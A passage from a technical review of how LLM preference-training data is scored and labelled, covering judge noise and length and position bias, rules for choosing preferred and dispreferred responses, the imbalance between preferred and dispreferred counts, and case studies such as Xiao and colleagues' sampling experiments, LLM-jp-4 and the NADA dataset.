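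It is less clear how much a finer scale improves training. Gondara and colleagues fine-tuned 66 models on responses selected in different ways. Selected responses generally beat random ones, but no scoring format was reliably better than another. Their experiment could detect only fairly large differences, and it used supervised fine-tuning, so it didn't test how dispreferred responses were labelled.

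### Noise and bias

A judge's score can change when the same judge scores the same response again. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), even the best judges disagreed with themselves between runs about a quarter of the time. Scores also bunched near the top, with some judges averaging between 7 and 8 out of 10 on dispreferred responses. Averaging repeated scores reduces the variation between runs, but it doesn't remove a bias present in every call. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) averages 64 calls per candidate for some of its judges.

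The best-known bias is a preference for longer responses. Ten of the twelve judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested chose the longer response more often than the annotators did. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that people are not a neutral standard either.

Reward models can be biased towards either longer or shorter responses. Fein and colleagues paired each incorrect mathematics answer with a short correct answer and with a wordy version of that correct answer. An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose it when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, were less likely to choose a correct answer when it was wordy. A filter that favours shorter responses could introduce the same bias against wordy correct answers.

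Direct comparisons have their own bias, toward the response shown first or the one shown second. Gondara and colleagues tested for this by having judge models compare a response with itself. DeepSeek and Qwen returned a tie at least 95.8% of the time, but Nemotron did so only 42.3% of the time and strongly favored the first position. Showing each pair in both orders cancels a constant position bias but doubles the number of comparisons.

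### Agreement among evaluators as a filter

If any one judge is unreliable, developers can keep only the responses on which several judges agree. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Mistral-7B to write four responses to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of Qwen3-8B scored every response from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and subtracted up to 0.15 points from all three scores. A response counted as preferred if all three scores were at least 7, and as dispreferred if all three were at most 4. In both cases, the variance of the three scores also had to be below 2.5.

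An explanation of opportunity cost scored 9, 9 and 8 and became a preferred response. A careless account of photosynthesis scored 3, 2 and 4 and became a dispreferred one. An answer claiming that fasting cures diabetes and raises IQ scored 6, 3 and 7, and the filter discarded it because the scores differed too much. This is a weakness of requiring agreement, because developers would want to train against false answers that are fluently written.

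The filter kept 3.45% of the total, with 951 preferred and 920 dispreferred responses, a ratio close to 1:1. Yao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on them with KTO, a loss that takes single labelled responses. All the trained models in the table used KTO.

| Training data | Responses | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 7.41 |
| UltraFeedback | 20,000 | 7.25 |
| All candidates, no filter | 54,236 | 7.05 |
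| Random selection | 1,871 | 7.10 |
| Selected by helpfulness only | 1,871 | 7.18 |
| Three evaluators, no critic | 2,043 | 7.24 |
| Three evaluators and critic | 1,871 | 7.50 |

The final model also followed more verifiable instructions than the starting model (57.3% against 52.7%). On 129 held-out prompts, GPT-4o compared the final model's answers with those of a model trained with SimPO, another preference method. It preferred the final model's answers in 50.4% of cases and the SimPO model's in 27.1%.

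The results don't clearly show that the gains came from agreement between evaluators. Filtering with three evaluators raised the MT-Bench score by 0.19 over no filter, and adding the critic raised it by another 0.26, even though the critic removed only 172 responses. If the scores are whole numbers, subtracting at most 0.15 can change the outcome only for responses whose lowest score is exactly 7. It is also puzzling that dropping the variance limit increased the set to about 4,300. The other conditions already keep the three scores within three points of each other, so the limit can exclude only combinations such as 7, 7 and 10.

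The evaluators were probably not very independent either. The median variance among their three scores was zero, so at least half of the responses got the same score for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. One model gave all three scores, and they may largely reflect its general impression of the response. Using different models doesn't guarantee an improvement. In PRIMEAPE, majority votes of five, nine and twelve judges all did slightly worse than the best single judge.

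The gains were also uneven. Mistral's score on the mathematics questions fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the conciseness evaluator penalized long derivations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the filter kept almost the same share of responses, but the model's score fell from 7.85 to 7.80 after training. Building the data and training took 13.8 GPU-hours, compared with 2.0 for ordinary DPO. Replacing Qwen with Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator changed more than a quarter of the selected set, but the MT-Bench score stayed at about 7.45. No one checked the full set of candidates against human judgements.

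### Errors between neighbouring ranks

Noise rarely makes a terrible response look better than an excellent one. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$. Two responses whose true qualities differ by $\Delta$ then come out in the wrong order with probability

$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

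where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take the invented record with scores of 9, 8, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 as the true qualities, and let $s = 1$. The 9 and the 8 change places 24% of the time and the 8 and the 5 about 1.7% of the time, while the 9 and the 1 practically never do. Averaging four independent scores halves $s$ and reduces the first figure to about 8%. Bias follows the same pattern: a bonus of 1.5 points for length can reverse the 9 and the 8 but not the 9 and the 1. In Landesberg's direct comparisons, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% when the reference scores were close to 94.1% when they were far apart.

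A pair made from the best and the worst response is therefore fairly unlikely to be in the wrong order, while a full ranking depends on many close decisions. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes little if the loss accounts for how close they are. Errors matter more near a cut-off between preferred and dispreferred responses, where a small one can put a response on the wrong side and reverse the direction of its training. If the rule splits the invented record at its mean of 4.5, a one-point error can misplace the 5 or either of the 4s.

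Common quality checks can miss such errors. In Landesberg's main test, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 over all responses but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts on which all the responses were good or all were bad. Choosing the highest-scored of four responses gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. A reward model's accuracy can be just as uninformative, since corrupting 10% of the preference labels in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points.

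## Rules for choosing preferred and dispreferred responses

Once every response has a score, developers can choose among many labelling rules. Some rules use every response, while others leave most of them out.

### Seven rules applied to one record

The table applies seven rules to the invented record, whose scores are 9, 8, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The last column gives the average score difference between a preferred and a dispreferred response.

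| Rule | Preferred | Dispreferred | Ratio | Unused | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 9 | 1 | 1:1 | 6 | 8.0 |
| Best against a random other | 9 | any one of the rest | 1:1 | 6 | 5.1 |
| Best against all others | 9 | 8, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1:7 | 0 | 5.1 |
| Top two against bottom two | 9, 8 | 2, 1 | 2:2 | 4 | 7.0 |
| Above the mean against the rest | 9, 8, 5 | 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3:5 | 0 | 4.5 |
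| Pass mark of 7 | 9, 8 | 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2:6 | 0 | 5.3 |
| All ordered pairs | winner of each pair | loser of each pair | 27 pairs | 0 | 3.4 |

The rules differ most on good responses that aren't the best. Three rules mark the response scored 8 as preferred, "best against worst" leaves it out, and "best against all others" marks it as dispreferred even though only one response scored higher. The response scored 5 is preferred if the cut-off is the mean, 4.5, and dispreferred if the cut-off is 7.

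With all ordered pairs, most responses are preferred in some pairs and dispreferred in others. The 9 wins all seven of its pairs, the 8 wins six and loses one, each 4 wins three and loses three, and the 1 loses all seven.

For a pairwise loss, a 3:5 split gives 15 pairs and a 2:6 split gives 12, while a loss that compares two sets can use either split directly.

A pass mark is the only rule in the table that uses a fixed standard. Lowering it from 7 to 5 changes the ratio of preferred to dispreferred responses to 3:5, and raising it to 9 changes the ratio to 1:7. A pass mark can also make all eight responses preferred or all eight dispreferred. Under the other rules, at least one response is always preferred unless all the scores are equal, so a bad answer can count as preferred because the others are worse. Developers can combine the two approaches, for example by choosing the best response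 only if it reaches a minimum score.

### Drawing the dispreferred response at random

The standard practice is to pair the best response with the worst. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, instead sampled 32 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each UltraFeedback prompt, took the highest-scoring one as preferred, and drew the dispreferred one at random from the rest after applying a length threshold. They wanted more variety among the dispreferred responses, less risk that the policy would exploit flaws in the scorer, and pairs of balanced length.

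The trained policy's answers changed in length despite the threshold. The method scores a response by how much more likely it is under a well-aligned model than under a weaker one. After training on these scores, the policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 17% longer than before. When the scores came from ArmoRM, a trained reward model, the answers were 13% shorter. The labelling rule was the same both times, so the scorer is the likely cause.

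Choosing the dispreferred response at random, rather than taking the worst one, makes the gap between the two responses in a pair much smaller. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of 32 responses lies on average about 2.1 standard deviations below the mean, whereas a random response other than the best lies close to the mean. The expected gap therefore falls from 4.1 to 2.1 standard deviations. The smaller gap may matter little for training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* discusses work by Khaki and colleagues (2024), who got similar results on several tasks with the worst response and with a random one.

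### Best against worst with more samples

In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), Xiao, Ye and colleagues kept the best-against-worst rule but varied the number of responses sampled per prompt from 5 to 200, and up to 400 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which they first fine-tuned on conversations, and an instruction-tuned version of each. Each model answered UltraFeedback prompts at a temperature of 0.8, and ArmoRM scored the answers. The researchers then trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO.

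Sampling more responses improves the best one, but it didn't reliably improve the policy. Results for the fine-tuned Llama fluctuated, and those for the other three models declined, in one case after a slight improvement. The table shows the figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started at 23.8%. The middle column gives the expected position of the best response if scores are normally distributed.

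| Samples per prompt | Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 2.32 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 2.97 | 42.0% |

The expected positions come from the formula

$$e_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\, dz$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor $n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}$ is the density of the highest of $n$ scores, because any one of the $n$ can land at $z$ while the other $n-1$ fall below it. By symmetry, the worst response lies on average $e_n$ standard deviations below the mean. Going from 20 samples to 400 therefore widens the expected gap from 3.7 to 5.9 standard deviations, but the win rate fell by almost five points.

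Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, since the training loss kept falling with more samples while the win rate did not improve. Their mathematical argument for this is less convincing. They put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss and argue that a wide gap between the scores saturates the loss, leaving little to learn. But the loss contains implicit rewards, not ArmoRM's scores, so a pair with a wide gap starts with the same weight as any other. The policy may still learn to separate such pairs sooner, after which their weight shrinks, and this would fit the low training loss.

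### Seven positions and 21 pairings

To find out which pairs work better, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each prompt's scores. They then picked seven responses: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. These seven can be paired in 21 ways, with the higher-scoring response always preferred. They built a dataset from each pairing and trained all four models on each one, which gave 84 policies.

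Preferring the response at $\mu + 2\sigma$ over the one at $\mu - 2\sigma$ usually gave the best results. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pairing gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, compared with 34.63% when the dispreferred response was at $\mu + \sigma$ instead. Even the weakest pairings didn't make a model worse than before training.

The researchers repeated 11 of the pairings with 400 samples per prompt. The table gives the win rates, again for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

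| Dispreferred response | Highest preferred | $\mu + 2\sigma$ preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| $\mu$ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.42% | – |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that taking the dispreferred response from $\mu - 2\sigma$ is crucial. The figures support only the weaker claim that the dispreferred response should be neither the very worst nor close to the best. When the highest-rated response is preferred, moving the dispreferred one from $\mu - 2\sigma$ up to $\mu$ lowers the benchmark score by less than one point, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.8 points that Chen and colleagues reported for their scores on the same benchmark. Moving it down to the lowest-rated response lowers the score by seven points.

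This sudden drop is odd because, if scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 400 lies only about one standard deviation below $\mu - 2\sigma$, while moving two standard deviations up from $\mu - 2\sigma$ makes almost no difference. The lowest-scoring response may differ in kind from the others, for example by being garbled or cut off. Training on it would then correct a failure that the policy rarely produces. Reading a few hundred of these responses would show whether this is so.

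A further test added positions at three and four standard deviations from the mean. The low positions gave about the same results as the lowest response, and the high ones about the same as the highest. This was almost inevitable with 200 samples, because the lowest of 200 normally distributed scores is expected to fall 2.75 standard deviations below the mean, so the response closest to $\mu - 4\sigma$ is nearly always the lowest one.

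Small records have the same problem at two standard deviations. In the invented record of eight responses, $\mu - 2\sigma$ is about −0.7 and $\mu + 2\sigma$ is about 9.7. The closest responses are those scored 1 and 9, so the favoured pairing is the best response against the worst.

### Best of n against worst of five

Xiao and colleagues therefore propose a rule that doesn't require estimating the distribution. The preferred response is the highest-scoring of all $n$ responses, and the dispreferred response is the lowest-scoring of five chosen at random. As $n$ grows, the preferred response improves while the dispreferred one stays about as good. In the invented record, the response scoring 9 would be preferred. In 62.5% of draws, the dispreferred response would be the one scoring 1, in 27% the one scoring 2, and in the rest one scoring 3 or 4.

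With five samples, this rule is the same as pairing the best response with the worst. Increasing the number of samples from 5 to 200 improved all four models, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly between 100 and 200. Results also improved with a different reward model, Skywork, before levelling off. On school mathematics problems, the extra samples made hardly any difference. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 76.9% after training with 5 samples per prompt and 77.3% with 200.

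The researchers use the worst of five responses as a stand-in for the response at $\mu - 2\sigma$. But for normal scores, $e_5$ is 1.16, so the worst of five lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, much closer to $\mu - \sigma$. It falls at or below $\mu - 2\sigma$ for only about 11% of prompts. The worst of about 27 responses would lie at $\mu - 2\sigma$ on average. The researchers' appendix approximates $e_n$ by $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, which is accurate only for very large $n$. At $n = 5$ it gives 1.79, which may be why the two positions seemed close to the researchers.

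Choosing the worst of five responses as the dispreferred one may still be a good rule. Dispreferred responses at $\mu - \sigma$ did almost as well as those at $\mu - 2\sigma$, and the worst of five is above the mean for only 3% of prompts. It is also seldom as extreme as the worst of 200.

The size of the rule's gain is harder to establish. The best pairing's 48.18% is about three points above the 45.23% that Xiao and colleagues got from best against worst with five samples. But the SimPO paper, whose set-up they followed, had reported 48.2% for DPO with five samples from the same model. The two implementations of the ordinary rule therefore differ by as much as the claimed improvement. When Xiao and colleagues compare their new method with those earlier results, they give its win rate at 400 samples as 49.1%. This matches the 49.09% for the highest response against $\mu - 2\sigma$, and the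 win rates without length control match too, so the figure may not come from the worst-of-five rule. The decline of best against worst is better supported, because it comes from one implementation and appears in several models.

### How much the dispreferred response matters

The experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* used mostly responses from other models. They started from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B and took prompts from UltraFeedback and from Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations. Each prompt had five responses, which a reward model sorted into best, high, medium, low and worst. The experiments fixed one side of each preference pair and varied the other. The table gives length-controlled win rates, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7%.

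| Preferred / dispreferred | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best / low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best / medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best / high | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| High / worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium / worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low / worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

On UltraFeedback, changing the preferred response moved the win rate by up to 10.7 points, while changing the dispreferred one moved it by at most 2.9. The corresponding figures for Open Assistant 2 were 5.7 and 1.7 points.

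A wider gap usually comes with a better preferred response, so a second experiment tried to separate the two effects. Raising the quality of the preferred responses while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 or 8.7 points of win rate, depending on the size of the gap. With identical preferred responses, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 reward points added 1.4 points of win rate, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8. Per reward point, improving the preferred responses added 2.3 to 4.0 points of win rate, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for widening the gap. In another comparison, the gain attributed to a wider gap was up to 4.6 points, but the preferred responses also differed in quality.

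The theoretical part works out which policy minimizes the DPO loss for given data. Suppose that, for a prompt $x$, the preferred responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the dispreferred ones independently from a distribution $\pi_l$. The best policy is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

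A labelling rule affects this policy only through the ratio of the preferred distribution to the dispreferred one. If a response is four times as common among the preferred responses as among the dispreferred ones, its weight relative to the reference model grows by a factor of 16 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by about a million at $\beta = 0.1$. One or two passes over a dataset produce a much smaller change, so the formula predicts the direction of training better than its final result.

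*What Matters in Data for DPO?* uses the formula to argue that preferred responses matter more than dispreferred ones. Two sets of dispreferred responses can differ greatly and still lead to similar policies, provided they differ only where preferred responses are rare. This argument doesn't show that such cases are typical. The two sides also have equal weight in the formula, since doubling $\pi_l$ for a response has the same effect as halving $\pi_w$. The claim that preferred responses matter more therefore has to rest on the experiments.

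### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies find that better preferred responses help. Xiao and colleagues found this with the dispreferred response at $\mu - 2\sigma$, although at 400 samples the highest-scoring response did no better than the one at $\mu + 2\sigma$. Both studies also find that the worst of a small group is a suitable dispreferred response. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the worst of five gave the highest win rate on both datasets. Because that group is so small, this result doesn't contradict the finding that the worst of 200 is a poor choice.

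The two studies differ on how much a badly chosen dispreferred response can lower the win rate. With the best response as preferred, win rates range from 28% to 49% in the 400-sample experiment, but only from 33.6% to 36.5% on UltraFeedback in the other study. One possible reason is that Xiao and colleagues tried more extreme positions. Their worst pairing matches the highest-scoring of 400 responses with one at $\mu + 2\sigma$ from the same model, and the two may be hard to tell apart.

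The source of the responses probably matters too. A policy can improve by imitating preferred responses that are better than its own, regardless of the dispreferred ones. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, supervised fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback responses alone gave a win rate of 35.8%, almost as high as the 36.5% from DPO on best-against-worst pairs. In the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, the policy generated both responses, so it had less to gain from imitation and more from the contrast between them.

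One result in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also goes against the paper's emphasis on preferred responses. Mixing dispreferred responses generated by the policy itself into the UltraFeedback data, at a share of 10%, raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. This gain was bigger than any from changing the quality of the dispreferred responses. When the preferred responses were of low quality, the same change added only 1.9 points. A rule based only on scores can't make use of policy-generated responses in this way, because it doesn't take into account which model wrote a response.

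### A current recipe

In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) built preference data for two Japanese language models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. They sampled four responses per prompt from the supervised fine-tuned version of each model, at a temperature of 1. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, scored most responses for helpfulness from 1 to 10. For prompts about safety, it used a scale from 1 to 5.

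The developers use the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring response as the dispreferred one. If several responses tie for the highest score, they pick one at random, and if several tie for the lowest, they keep up to two. They keep a prompt in the helpfulness data only if its best score is above 6 and at least 2 points above its worst. For the safety data, the best score must be above 3 and at least 1 point above the worst. The table applies the helpfulness rule to some invented scores.

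| Scores of the four responses | Result |
|---|---|
| 9, 7, 4, 4 | Two pairs: the 9 against each of the 4s |
| 9, 9, 6, 4 | One pair: a random 9 against the 4 |
| 8, 7, 7, 7 | Dropped, because the difference is less than 2 |
| 6, 3, 2, 1 | Dropped, because the best score is not above 6 |

A tie for the lowest score can produce a 1:2 ratio of preferred to dispreferred responses, but a tie for the highest score never produces 2:1. With only four samples, the rule avoids the extremes that hurt Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because the lowest of four normally distributed scores is on average only about one standard deviation below the mean.

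The final data contain 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. The filters seem to have removed more of the prompts on which the model reasoned at length. One mathematics source supplied 5,000 pairs for the 8B model when it used little reasoning but 874 when it used a lot. With more reasoning, the four answers to a prompt were probably all correct more often, which would leave no 2-point gap between them.

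Finally, the LLM-jp-4 developers removed pairs in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. They also told the judge not to penalize differences in the length of the reasoning. OLMo 3's filter for chat pairs instead limits the difference in length to 100 tokens. It therefore keeps a pair with 20 and 40 tokens, which the LLM-jp-4 filter removes, and removes a pair with 1,000 and 1,400 tokens, which the LLM-jp-4 filter keeps.

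## Why dispreferred responses usually outnumber preferred ones

Prompts tend to have more dispreferred than preferred responses when developers pick a single winner, set a strict pass mark, gather failures because they are easy to collect, or choose prompts that models get wrong. No survey appears to count both kinds of response across public datasets, so the claim that dispreferred responses usually outnumber preferred ones rests on how developers build their data and on a few published counts.

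### One winner per prompt

If a rule marks only the best of $n$ responses as preferred, the other $n-1$ are dispreferred, however good they are. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), UltraFeedback contains 255,864 scored responses. Marking the best response to each of its 63,967 prompts as preferred leaves about 192,000 dispreferred ones, a ratio of 1:3. With the 32 responses per prompt that Xu and colleagues sampled, the ratio would be 1:31. This imbalance affects training only if developers keep the extra dispreferred responses. Xu and colleagues drew only one dispreferred response per prompt, and the binarized version of UltraFeedback does the same, so both datasets are balanced.

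When annotators must pick the best of $J$ responses from the same model, each response has a $1/J$ chance of winning, because the order of the responses is arbitrary. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds the option to reject all of them. The ratio of preferred to dispreferred responses then also depends on the share of prompts without a winner, which varies with how good the model is and how strict the annotators are.

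The paper advises against resampling such data to even out the shares, because this distorts the estimated rewards. The size of the distortion follows from the standard choice model, in which annotators reject all the responses with probability

$$p(\text{none} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{r_j}}$$

where $r_j$ is the reward of response $j$. Suppose developers keep only a fraction $w$ of the records in which annotators rejected everything. The remaining data then look as if every reward were higher by $\log(1/w)$. With $w = 1/2$, a single response that annotators accept half the time appears to be acceptable two thirds of the time. The ranking of the responses survives, but the line between acceptable and unacceptable moves.

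### A strict pass mark on hard prompts

Suppose a model's response to a given prompt passes a check with probability $p$. Among $n$ independent samples, the expected number of passes is $np$, and the chance of no passes is $(1-p)^n$. With a 20% pass rate and eight samples, a prompt gets 1.6 passes and 6.4 failures on average, and about 17% of such prompts get no passes. The table gives results for other pass rates, also with eight samples. Its last column covers only prompts with at least one pass and one failure.

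| Pass rate | Expected passes and failures | No pass | No failure | Ratio where both occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 and 7.6 | 66% | under 0.1% | 1:5.7 |
| 20% | 1.6 and 6.4 | 17% | under 0.1% | 1:3.2 |
| 50% | 4 and 4 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1:1 |
| 80% | 6.4 and 1.6 | under 0.1% | 17% | 3.2:1 |
| 95% | 7.6 and 0.4 | under 0.1% | 66% | 5.7:1 |

A loss that contrasts a preferred response with a dispreferred one can't use prompts that have only one kind. Dropping those prompts reduces the imbalance because it removes the most lopsided ones. At a 5% pass rate, the ratio of preferred to dispreferred responses goes from 1:19 across all prompts to 1:5.7 across the usable prompts.

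A dataset can also be balanced overall but imbalanced within prompts. If half of the prompts have a pass rate of 5% and the other half 95%, the dataset has equal numbers of passes and failures, but with eight responses per prompt, almost no prompt has four of each.

A pass mark is stricter when a response must meet several conditions at once. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) applies two such rules to UltraFeedback's ratings. One counts a response as correct if it scores at least 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and instruction-following, and the other requires a 5 for both honesty and truthfulness. If 60% of responses met each of two conditions independently, only 36% would meet both, and the ratio of correct to incorrect responses would fall from 1.5:1 to 1:1.8. Ratings of the same response tend to be similar, so the real drop is probably smaller.

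### Failures are cheap

A model can generate bad responses in bulk, while a reliably good one may require an expert or a checked reference answer. *TOUMAII* (2026) is a dataset of 4.5 million pairs for training models to call tools (write structured requests to run functions, such as a weather lookup). The preferred response is a reference answer, and a model generates the dispreferred one. Some of these generated responses contain no readable tool call, and others call the wrong function. With this method, developers can pair one reference answer with failures from as many models as they like.

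Models produce fewer failed responses as they improve. When the TOUMAII developers cleaned their data, they mostly removed pairs in which the generated response scored the same as the reference.

Including weak models in the pool for contrast, as the OLMo 3 team did, also increases the number of dispreferred responses if developers keep every response. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the smaller models occasionally wrote high-scoring responses but often failed.

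Two of the selection methods in ActiveUltraFeedback choose a pair of responses before the judge scores anything, so they need only two scores per prompt and produce a 1:1 ratio of preferred to dispreferred responses. Finding the best and worst responses directly requires scoring every candidate. Developers who have already done that scoring have a reason to use the remaining responses too.

### Prompts chosen because models fail on them

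Safety datasets often start from prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. *BeaverTails* (2023) labels each answer to such prompts as safe or unsafe. In its smaller version, 57.32% of the 30,207 question-and-answer pairs are unsafe. In the larger version, which has 16,851 prompts and 99,734 different pairs, 55.36% are unsafe. If safe answers count as preferred and unsafe ones as dispreferred, the ratios of preferred to dispreferred are about 1:1.3 and 1:1.2.

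The ratio also depends on which model wrote the answers. According to *Granite Guardian* (2024), they came from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model. A current model trained to refuse harmful requests would probably give mostly safe answers to the same prompts, reversing the ratio. BeaverTails also contains separate human rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Labeling answers by these rankings would give different counts, because the less harmful of two unsafe answers would be preferred.

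Filtering prompts for reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. The OLMo 3 developers removed prompts that their model solved in at least six of eight attempts. If every number of successes from zero to eight were equally common, this filter would lower the average number of successes per prompt from 4 to 2.5 and change the ratio of successes to failures from 1:1 to 1:2.2.

### How the NADA dataset became imbalanced

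All of these causes except the pass-rate arithmetic are easy to see in NADA (Normative Alignment Data), the dataset described in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*. Seven experts spent about a year building it to align models with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. They entered questions on a platform that showed answers from three models side by side. One was a commercial frontier model and the other two ran locally, one of them being the model the developers wanted to align. The developers had considered showing answers from more models, but reading so many long answers was too demanding.

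The experts labelled the answers as great, acceptable or unacceptable, and kept a question only if at least one answer was unacceptable. They then wrote a better answer, edited a model's answer or adapted material from other sources. The rejected answers came from the same session and needed no further work. Of the 2,546 questions with an expert-approved answer, 303 had no answer explicitly marked unacceptable, which left 2,243 for the preference data. The table shows how many of these questions have a given number of accepted or rejected answers.

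| Number of responses | Prompts with that many accepted | Prompts with that many rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,145 | 154 |
| 2 | 86 | 1,298 |
| 3 | 9 | 753 |
| 4 or more | 3 | 38 |

The reported total of 5,329 rejected responses is slightly higher than these counts allow. No prompt has more than five, so the table accounts for at most 5,199. With 2,357 accepted responses, either total gives a ratio of accepted to rejected responses between 1:2.2 and 1:2.3.

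Part of the imbalance seems to come from good answers that the developers left out. For 1,452 prompts, the experts rejected only one or two answers, even though the platform normally showed three. The experts presumably found the others satisfactory, unless they left them unlabelled. Most of these answers are not in the dataset as accepted responses, since nearly every prompt has exactly one accepted response, usually written by an expert. Including them all could have added as many as about 1,600 accepted responses and brought the ratio to about 1:1.3.

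This imbalance is hard to see in the 5,386 pairs because accepted responses are repeated. If all three models fail on a question and an expert writes one good answer, that answer appears in three pairs. On the accepted side, 3,029 entries repeat a response used in another pair, compared with 57 on the rejected side. A pairwise loss trains on the repeated answer each time it appears.

### What training on NADA achieved

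The developers trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The baseline used their usual data. The second version added the experts' answers as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, and the third also added the preference pairs. Three senior experts, who had led the teams that built the data, compared the versions on 150 new questions without knowing which version produced each answer.

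| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Tie | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against demonstrations | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline against demonstrations and pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Demonstrations against demonstrations and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The demonstrations clearly helped, but the effect of the pairs is uncertain. The difference in the last row isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.166$), and the judges agreed on individual questions barely more often than chance would predict. The pairs also made up less than 3% of the preference data in training. They may have added little because all their prompts were already in the demonstrations, so the model had already learned to imitate expert-approved answers to them. No version used a balanced subset of the pairs, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of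 the ratio.

### When preferred responses are the majority

If responses to an easy prompt pass 80% of the time, eight samples give 6.4 passes and 1.6 failures on average, so preferred responses outnumber dispreferred ones. Splitting at the mean can also put most responses in the preferred group, depending on how the scores are distributed. In the invented record, however, a few high scores raise the mean above the median, so fewer than half of the responses count as preferred.

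Now suppose the scores are 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 1. The mean is 7.5, below the median of 8, so seven responses are preferred and one is dispreferred. Without the response scored 1, the mean would be about 8.4 and all four 8s would be dispreferred, so a single garbled answer can change the labels of four good ones. The rule that prefers only the best response still gives one preferred response and seven dispreferred ones, including two of the 9s.

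Gupta and colleagues split responses at the mean score and count scores exactly at the mean as dispreferred, which matters on coarse scales. The scores 5, 4, 4 and 3 are symmetric around their mean of 4, but only the 5 is above it, so they split 1:3. If all the scores are equal, no response is above the mean and the algorithm skips the prompt.

Statisticians measure this kind of asymmetry with the skewness of the scores:

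$$g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s} \right)^3$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the prompt's mean score and $s$ is the standard deviation. Skewness is negative when most scores are fairly high and a few are very low. The mean then usually lies below the median.

*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) measured the skewness of reward scores for four language models, each with three reward models. When ArmoRM scored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses, the scores were negatively skewed for the vast majority of AlpacaEval prompts. The other two reward models' scores for Qwen were much less negatively skewed. For the remaining language models, the choice of reward model made little difference to the skew. Developers who split Qwen's responses at the mean score could therefore get mostly preferred responses with ArmoRM and a more even split with another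 reward model.

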